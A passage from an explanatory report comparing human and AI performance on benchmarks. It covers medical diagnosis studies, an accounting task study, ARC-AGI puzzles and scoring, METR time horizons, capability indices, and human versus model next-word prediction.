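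In the experiment on 20 virtual patients, Brodeur and colleagues measured completeness separately from judgement. Two physicians marked how well each write-up documented the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, fully qualified physicians on 28 of 80, and doctors in training on 16 of 72. But the model's lists of diagnoses did not include significantly more of the dangerous ones than either group's lists did.

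In another experiment, on six diagnostic cases that have never been published, the model's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%. The difference was not significant either, because the model answered each case only once. The model's estimated lead was 20 points, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 41.

The last experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only the text available at that stage. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one rater said "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

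| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

On arrival, when doctors know least about a patient, o1 was right about 9 more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. When patients were admitted, it led the first physician by only 2. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), called these results "superhuman". The version in *Science* dropped the word and described the model as outperforming physician baselines. The later wording is more accurate, since two physicians can't represent the best diagnosticians, or even typical ones.

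A Chinese comparison with more, though less experienced, doctors had a similar result. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* reports that 15 junior emergency doctors identified the main diagnosis in 77.5% of 154 real cases, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 90.0%.

The conditions under which doctors are tested can affect their scores as much as which doctors are chosen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test in which a Microsoft system built around OpenAI's o3 solved 85.5% of difficult published cases, while 21 practising physicians solved about 20%. The physicians did not have their usual tools. Doctors normally look things up and ask colleagues about difficult cases, so 20% is a poor estimate of how often they would solve such cases at work.

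### Can doctors improve a model's answer?

A doctor who scores lower than a model may still have knowledge that the model lacks. One way to test this is to let the doctor see the model's answer. Two of the earlier studies that Brodeur and colleagues drew on gave some physicians access to GPT-4. On the management cases, physicians with access scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42%). On the six unpublished diagnostic cases, they scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers.

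HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tested this more directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 realistic medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. Some doctors then wrote replies on their own, and others edited replies from models. With OpenAI's September 2024 models, the unaided doctors scored lowest, but doctors who edited a model's reply improved it. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors' replies.

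HealthBench also favours models in some ways. Doctors rarely answer patients in long chat messages, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a criterion is easier to meet in a thorough reply than a brief one. The grader, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models that outscored the doctors. It agreed with doctors' judgements about as often as doctors agreed with one another, but it could still have been biased towards the style of its own replies.

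The best score, 0.60 out of 1 from o3, was above the doctors' score but well below the maximum. Less than a year earlier, GPT-4o had scored 0.32.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work, such as consultations and documentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors scored 43.7 with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro about matched the doctors at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. A lack of time or tools therefore doesn't explain why the doctors scored lower than some models here, though it might explain their 20% on the published cases.

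OpenAI built this test too, and its own product has the largest lead. But the way examples were chosen and weighted should have helped the doctors. About a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in models, and OpenAI gave extra weight to the hardest conversations. If "hardest" means hardest for models, an ordinary selection of conversations might show a larger lead.

### Few studies use real patients

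Stanford HAI reports that nearly half of the more than 500 clinical AI studies in one review used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, traces the finding to Bedi and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. Their review covers studies published up to February 2024, before any of the reasoning models described here were released.

A newer review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The earlier review's figure was 5%, but the two reviews may have counted differently, so the difference does not necessarily mean the share rose. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies were randomised trials with real patients, the kind of study that can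 best show whether patients fare better.

Chen and colleagues also found that models outperformed people in only 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. This figure covers every model since 2022, weak and strong, and people at every level of training, so it does not contradict the results above. It summarizes the literature fairly but is a poor guide to how current models perform. Nor does it show that human performance is a limit, because the share would then have to be zero.

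Some studies changed the test to make it less like an exam. In one that Handler describes, researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell for all the leading models, in some cases by more than a third. The questions became harder because test-takers could no longer recognise the right answer and had to rule out every wrong one, though Handler writes that the clinical reasoning required did not change. Without scores from doctors on the altered questions, the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

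Handler's article also reports that models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. In a test of reasoning under uncertainty, they performed more like medical students than experienced physicians, and they tended to commit to one answer when the case was ambiguous. The studies date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Medical Economics (2026) reports that models still scored lower on BRIDGE, which uses text from health records and consultations, than on exam questions.

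### Twelve accountants

In October 2026 the company Mercor published a comparison on office work, described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). It hired 12 licensed accountants, whom Mercor calls junior, with an average of five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. The tasks imitated closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to find the right figures in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

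The accountants scored about 37% on average, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

These accountants could score 37% while getting most things right, because the tasks contained hidden requirements that built on one another, and one overlooked number could spoil much of the table. If a figure depends on ten steps and an accountant does each correctly 90% of the time, the figure will be right 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. A model that does each step correctly 99.5% of the time will get it right 95% of the time. Small differences in accuracy at each step therefore produce large differences in score. The task writers had expected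 junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%.

Barton calculates that each scoring criterion met cost $10.35 for an accountant and $0.21 for the model, a 49-fold difference. Much of this gap comes from the accountants' low scores. If they had met every criterion in the same time, the cost per criterion would have been about $3.80, still 18 times the model's.

Twelve people and four tasks are a small sample. If each of the model's attempts were an independent test, 20 successes out of 20 would still be compatible with a true success rate of 86%. The attempts were repeated runs at the same four tasks, so they are even weaker evidence of how the model would do on a fifth task. The accountants also lacked the colleagues and knowledge of the company that they would have at work. On these tasks, though, the model's lead of 63 points over the accountants' average, and about ten over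 the best individual result, is hard to attribute to chance.

Mercor recruits experts and sells data and tests to companies that develop AI, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to benchmarks that need experts to build. But it also finds work for professionals, so a finding that models outperform licensed professionals is less obviously good for it. Barton says that Mercor considered not publishing the finding for fear of misinterpretation, and that the finding does not mean accountants are replaceable.

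### An exam as a stand-in for the job

Many professionals object to all such comparisons because an exam is only a proxy and has been validated only on people. Mitchell raised the same objection to reading benchmarks, and it is valid but limited. A doctor who passed a medical exam probably also learned in medical school how to calm a frightened patient, but a model with the same score may have learned medicine only from text. Even for people, licensing bodies typically require education and experience as well as an exam, as NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026) explains.

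GPT-4's bar exam result fits the objection. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile on multiple-choice questions and the 15th on the writing tasks, which are closer to what lawyers do. Anyone who saw only the multiple-choice score would have overestimated GPT-4's ability as a lawyer. Martínez adds that the exam tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, so even a perfect score would leave much of what a practising lawyer needs to know untested.

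If the objection fully explained models' lead, they should lose it as tests become more like the job. The evidence on this is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that how models compared with people depended strongly on how realistic the task was. But o1 outperformed both physicians on unedited records of real emergency patients, which is about as realistic as a written test of diagnosis can be. That test still covered only part of the job. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs care first, where to send patients and what to do immediately, and that they also rely on what they see and hear.

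The objection also applies to people's scores. Mercor's accountants averaged 37% on a test made of accounting tasks, and nobody would conclude that they can't do the job they are licensed to do. A score on an artificial test, whether low or high, is weak evidence of competence at the job. The gap between exam and job is therefore a reason to test models at work rather than assume that they would fail there. Handler reports one such test in Kenya, where an AI system that reviewed urgent care visits in the background reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. The system worked alongside clinicians, so the test did not show that a model could replace them.

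Barton expects comparisons like Mercor's to become harder to make. Some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person could not complete them without similar time and help.

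## ARC-AGI and METR time horizons: tests scored in human units

The exams and work tasks in the previous section are hard for most people. ARC-AGI, by contrast, is a series of benchmarks whose makers look for puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI systems can't. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more. The foundation tests new puzzles on members of the public and discards those that too few people solve, so the human score depends partly on this selection.

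### Two human baselines for the same puzzles

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell of the answer right. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one puzzle whose grid contains coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes in it. The test-taker has to cut out the framed area, resize the shapes and fit each one into the matching hole.

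The first human test of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles involved only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (*H-ARC*, 2024) later gave the 800 public puzzles to 1,729 crowdworkers, most of whom got five each. About ten people tried each of the 400 puzzles in the harder half, the evaluation set. On average, they solved 60.2% within two attempts, but 97.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

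For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation paid 407 people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) states that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark, but people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final selection, or 75% if every puzzle counts equally. Epoch AI gives an average human score of 60%.

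ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, over several levels of increasing difficulty. About ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the private ones. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

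The table compares the two ways of reporting such results. It includes *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies that adopted ARC-AGI-2's way of counting.

| Test | Puzzles that enough people solved | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 97.8% (at least one of about ten people) | 60.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% (at least two of about ten) | 66% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100% (at least two of ten or more) | 42% |
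| ARCANA | 96% (at least two of six) | 69% |

Simple probability explains most of the gap. If each of ten people has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. The higher figure is therefore like the score of a team that gets full marks whenever any two members are right, without having to decide whose answers are right. The higher figure also includes some luck, because a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve still has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten people and so entering the benchmark.

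The 100% human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 does not come from anyone taking the whole test. The average participant attempted about 33 of 1,848 test grids. Another drawback of this baseline is that no model can score above 100%.

### Model scores from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on puzzles kept off the web, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. On the public puzzles that the crowdworkers had tried, it scored 82.8% and 91.5% respectively. Both public scores are well above the average worker's 60.2% but below 97.8%, the share of puzzles that at least one worker solved.

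OpenAI had trained this preview on some of the public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version and scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize's announcement also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

The table shows how scores, in percent, have risen since then. The figures from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

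| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, highest setting | 87.5 | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53.0 | 3.0 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is about 30 points above the average person's success rate but four points below the "100%" human figure, so whether the model counts as superhuman depends on which baseline is used.

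Ten of the listed entries on ARC-AGI-1 have the same score, 98.5%. Perhaps they all fail the same one or two puzzles, either because those puzzles are unusually hard or because the expected answers are doubtful.

Memorised answers can't explain the results on puzzles that nobody outside the foundation has seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the foundation's 2026 competition passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs run without an internet connection.

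Practice on similar puzzles is harder to exclude. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the foundation's instructions did not say which colour each number stood for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC-AGI's colours. Its training data must have contained a good deal about the benchmark. A developer can also generate millions of new puzzles of the same type, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that a program confirms. The model's scores would still be accurate after such training, but they would show less about how it handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

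### Credit for being more efficient than people

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs to finish each level the first time they see it. An action is a move in the game, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* currently defines a model's score for a level as (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model takes. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

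The foundation originally set h to the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten players and gave no extra credit for beating it, as The Decoder reported at the launch. In April 2026 it switched to the median among players who completed the level, using the slower of the middle two when there is an even number of them. In the game that only 2 of 14 people finished, h for the last level is therefore the slower finisher's number of actions.

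The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. (The paper's formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the later documentation caps the level score itself.) A game's score is an average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. This average can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so the maximum for a game is 100%.

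A model can therefore earn credit for being more efficient than people, but only to make up for a lower score on another level of the same game. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model gets the full 115% on the first four but needs 25% more actions than the baseline on the fifth, for a level score of 64%. Its score for the game is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.64)/15 = 98%. Without the extra credit it would be 88%.

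A model that matches the baseline on every level scores 100%, and so does a model that needs half as many actions. This cap matters because models have become much more efficient than the baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

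Astra's score depends on how much it can remember. It scored at most 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it writes for itself, and up to 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the same effect in July, scoring 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the second set-up seems the fairer comparison. GPT-6.2's 100% also comes from that set-up, according to Faisal.

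The comparison also favours models because the score depends on the number of moves, not the amount of thinking behind them. A model can consider thousands of plans before making a move, whereas the people had 20 to 30 minutes per game and no scratch pad. Astra's 99.9% score also cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

Some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of game. When Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record in July, the developer Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it scored 43.4, statistically level with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. The models that have since reached 97% or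 more on ARC-AGI-3 might do better on Witness. ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not make it an AGI.

### How the choice of tasks decides who is ahead

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people were still far better than models at the simple task of reading the time from pictures of analogue clocks. People were right 90.1% of the time and the best model 50.1%. The report predates GPT-6 Astra, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from below 1% to 100% in the eight months to November 2026, so the clock figure may no longer hold. People also led by a wide margin on *Last Translation Benchmark* as recently as September 2026, but contributors had chosen its texts because models mistranslated them.

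Choosing tasks this way can put either side ahead. Suppose a person and a model each solve half of 1,000 candidate puzzles, and their successes are unrelated. Both solve about 250, only the person solves another 250, only the model solves 250, and neither solves the rest. The benchmark's makers can then produce any of these results:

- keep the 500 puzzles the person solved: person 100%, model 50%
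- keep the 500 puzzles the person failed: person 0%, model 50%
- keep the 500 puzzles the model failed: person 50%, model 0%
- keep the 250 puzzles that only the person solved: person 100%, model 0%

ARC-AGI-2 is closest to the last of these. It discarded puzzles that fewer than two people solved and removed older ones that simple search programs had solved in a 2020 competition. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models got wrong, whether or not most people could answer them. Hardly anyone builds a benchmark from tasks that only models can do, because a test that models already pass cannot measure their progress. Benchmarks therefore tend to make models look worse relative to people than a random selection of tasks would.

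This advantage fades over time. The makers chose the puzzles because the models of that year failed them, but later models may solve them while the human score stays the same. Chollet's criterion for AGI allows for this. In December 2024 the foundation wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

The puzzles that were too hard for the ARC-AGI-2 panel, which ARC Prize has kept, could provide better evidence about a human ceiling. A model that solved many of them would have succeeded where most of the about ten people who tried each puzzle failed. But some of the puzzles may be faulty or ambiguous, so a low score would be hard to interpret.

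### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Most of the tasks involve software.

METR first pays programmers to do the tasks and times them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples that range from answering a question about a programming language, which takes a few seconds, to making a robot follow a curved path despite slipping wheels, which takes about 30 hours. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, so times of two and eight hours give a task length of √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

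Next, METR runs a model on the same tasks and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so METR can find the horizon where the curve crosses 50%.

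Suppose the fit gives h = 2 hours and b = 0.7. The model's chance of success is then 89% on 15-minute tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. At 80% reliability, the horizon is only about half an hour. These task lengths are the times humans need, and the model may take only a few minutes.

By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4 one of four minutes, and GPT-5 one of three hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Over several years the horizon has doubled about every six or seven months.

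METR's time-horizon scale has no human maximum, because it measures tasks by how long they take people, and a task can always be longer. A 50% success rate doesn't mean that the model is half as reliable as people, since people fail too and METR leaves their failures out of the times. If one programmer in three finishes a task in four hours and the others give up, it still counts as a four-hour task. A model that completes half of such tasks is more reliable than those programmers. But the scale can't include a task that no person can complete, because there is no human time for it.

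How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for models across different kinds of tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about 1.5 to 20 minutes. OpenAI's o1 had a 40-minute horizon on METR's tasks, but its more powerful version, o1-pro, scored 0.9% on the puzzles. So a 12-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours.

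METR does not have enough long tasks. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This was still too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely, and the 95% interval for its time horizon is 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection.

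The example curve shows why a horizon estimate can depend so much on a few tasks. With b = 0.7, a model with a horizon of 5 hours would complete 14% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 66 hours would complete 69%. A hundred such tasks would easily distinguish the two models, but three or four might not. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

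METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs for it. In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed the January collection as current. It also warned that METR may measure new models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

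### Placing people on a capability index

A capability index doesn't require timing anyone. It is a single scale fitted to many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes one way to build such an index. A model's expected score follows a curve that rises with the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty, much like the formula from educational testing used earlier for saturation. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the published scores.

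Models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Under the educational-testing formula, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its ability and 73% on one that is 1 unit easier. Suppose model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y. Its ability is then 1 unit above X's difficulty and equal to Y's. If model B has taken only Y and scores 73%, it is 1 unit above A and 2 units above X, so it should score about 88% on X. Human performance doesn't set an upper limit on this scale, just as it doesn't on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

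The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale by entering groups of them as if they were models. It took their scores from the published human baselines for each benchmark. Using mainly technical and scientific benchmarks, it obtained these positions:

| Group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Specialist | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
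| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of specialists | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The newest model in the data is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the table does not show how models from late 2026 would perform. The lab extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would match the top performer in October 2027.

The order of the human groups depends on which benchmarks the lab included. It had removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly ones that are easy for people and were hard for models, such as ARC-AGI-1 and tests of common sense. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the specialists. Researchers had given the common-sense tests mainly to ordinary people and the science tests mainly to specialists. The fit measures a question's difficulty by how badly models do on it, so ordinary people got a lot of credit for questions most of them find easy.

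The lab blames missing data, probably correctly. When it filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the specialist groups moved back above the average person, although the average person still ranked too high. Giving the same people both kinds of test would make such errors less likely. But the fit would still describe each group with one number, even though people and models find different things difficult.

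Most groups have only two to four scores, and some of these are weak evidence. For example, the specialists' score on MMLU is only an estimate by the benchmark's makers. For GPQA Diamond, the lab lists both 81.2% and 69.7%, and attributes the lower figure to experts recruited by OpenAI. Those experts did not help choose the questions, which supports the earlier suggestion that selection raised the original specialists' score.

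The top performer's position of 4.53 is based on two scores of 90%. One is the best player's score on GeoBench, which tests how well people can work out where a photograph was taken. The other is the olympiad medallist's score of 18 out of 20 on MATH. The lab used that score for the benchmark's hardest problems, although the 20 problems came from all levels of difficulty.

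## Next-word prediction: comparing people and models on the training task

Developers train language models to predict text, but none of the benchmarks described so far measures how well the models do that. Researchers compared people with models on this task in 2022, and even small models beat people, although those models wrote much worse than people do.

### Loss and perplexity

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in the text, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. Its loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, so here it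 is 2² = 4. Someone who narrowed every token down to four equally likely candidates would have the same perplexity.

Loss rises sharply when a predictor gives a very low probability to the token that actually comes next. If the model had given the third token a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, the loss on that token would be 10 bits, the average would be 4.3 and the perplexity about 20. A good predictor therefore has to assign accurate probabilities as well as identify the most likely token.

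No predictor can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text. Suppose that after a certain sentence half of all writers would put "tea" and half "coffee". The best possible prediction gives each word 50% and loses 1 bit. A predictor that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% loses 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, for an average of 1.74. In general:

average loss = H + Σ t(x) log₂(t(x)/h(x))

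Here t(x) is the true probability that token x comes next, and h(x) is the probability the predictor gave it. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictor has every probability right. H is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach, and the formula contains no term for human performance.

### Shannon's guessing game

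In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess text. In the first of two experiments, the subject guessed an unfamiliar text one letter at a time and got 69% of the letters right. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives this figure as the redundancy of the text. In the second experiment, the subject guessed each letter until they got it right, and Shannon counted the attempts.

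The counts give two bounds. If q₁ is the share of letters guessed on the first attempt, q₂ the share on the second, and so on, then the entropy H in bits per letter satisfies:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose someone guesses 80% of characters on the first attempt, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth. The lower bound is 0.50 bits per character and the upper bound is 1.02. Someone who knew nothing about English would need log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits for each letter or space, so a competent reader can predict most of what comes next.

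Shannon's own bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, given about 100 letters of text, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009). If a word with its space takes up 5.5 characters, these bounds correspond to very different perplexities per word, about 10 and about 140.

Later researchers did not narrow the range much. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter. They estimated the entropy at 1.3 bits from how fast the players' money grew, which at fair odds reveals the probabilities behind the bets. A 1996 compression program, which used no human guesses, gave about 1.5 bits. Researchers also disagreed about how much context helps. In Shannon's results, entropy fell as people saw more text, up to at least 100 letters, but *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* mentions a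 repeat in which context beyond 32 characters made no difference.

Low effort is a problem in these experiments too, as it was with crowdworkers. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) describes an online version of Shannon's experiment in which the website paused briefly after every attempt to stop volunteers from mashing buttons.

These experiments estimated the entropy of English from people's predictions, which are imperfect. By the formula above, a person's loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for bad predictions, so 1.3 bits is an upper bound on the entropy of English, and a better predictor could lower that bound. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits is less certain because it assumes that subjects always guess letters in order from most to least probable. If they don't, the true entropy could be lower.

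### Sixty people against GPT-3

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments that were the first to directly compare people and modern models on ordinary web text. A few claims had circulated earlier, including a 2020 presentation that put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The human figure came from a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded but did not predict any words. The researchers plotted these ratings against the perplexities of the models that wrote the sentences, then extended the curve far beyond the best model to the rating that human-written sentences received.

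In the first experiment, the researchers paid 60 people $30 an hour to play a guessing game on a website. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab, or members of a Facebook group. Each player guessed a random piece of text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, one token at a time, and saw the correct token after each guess. The researchers left out the 6.3% of tokens that players could not enter, such as line breaks.

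The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, was more accurate than each of the 60 players. With this many guesses, the standard error of the human average is well under one percentage point, so chance can't explain the 27-point gap between the players and GPT-3.

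Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is very little compared with a model's training, which for GPT-3 covered about 300 billion tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat a small model with enough practice, but they think it very unlikely that even the best could beat a much larger one.

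Contamination doesn't explain the result either. Some of the models had trained on the Pile, a text collection that may include some of the test pages. If they had memorised those pages, they should predict text they had trained on better than text they had not. But GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, predicted 57.9% of tokens correctly in its training text from the Pile and 58.0% in Pile text that its developers had held back.

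Tokenisation, the way a program splits text into tokens, is a more serious problem. A long or unusual word may be split into several tokens, and the players had not studied where the splits occur. The website rejected anything that wasn't a token, which helped, but a player could still think of the right word and enter the wrong piece of it. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably.

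They could not tell how much of that was due to tokenisation. The filter also removes many rare names, which often consist of several tokens. A model with wide knowledge is more likely to guess these names, and knowing them is part of predicting text, so the filter removes a real advantage of the models as well as an artificial one. The overall gap of 27 points probably exaggerates how much better GPT-3 was at guessing words, but it isn't clear by how much.

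Pooling people's answers doesn't seem to close the gap. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goldstein and others in which 50 people predicted the words of a podcast. As a group they were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. The sample was small, a single transcript of spoken language, but the group's score is close to the 29% on web text.

### Estimating human perplexity

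The guessing game records only a player's first choice, but models learn to give a probability to every token. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a text. Asking people to estimate the probability of the right token wouldn't work either, because the question reveals the answer.

In their second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. If a person thinks "tea" is twice as likely as "coffee" and four times as likely as "water", and nothing else is possible, then the probability of "tea" must be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 57%. With the full vocabulary this would still take about 50,000 comparisons for one prediction. But most tokens are so unlikely that they hardly affect the sum. The researchers therefore drew a small number of alternatives from GPT-2 small, which mostly proposes likely tokens, and corrected for how often it proposes each one:

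h(y) ≈ 1 / [(1/n) Σ r(x, y)/g(x)]

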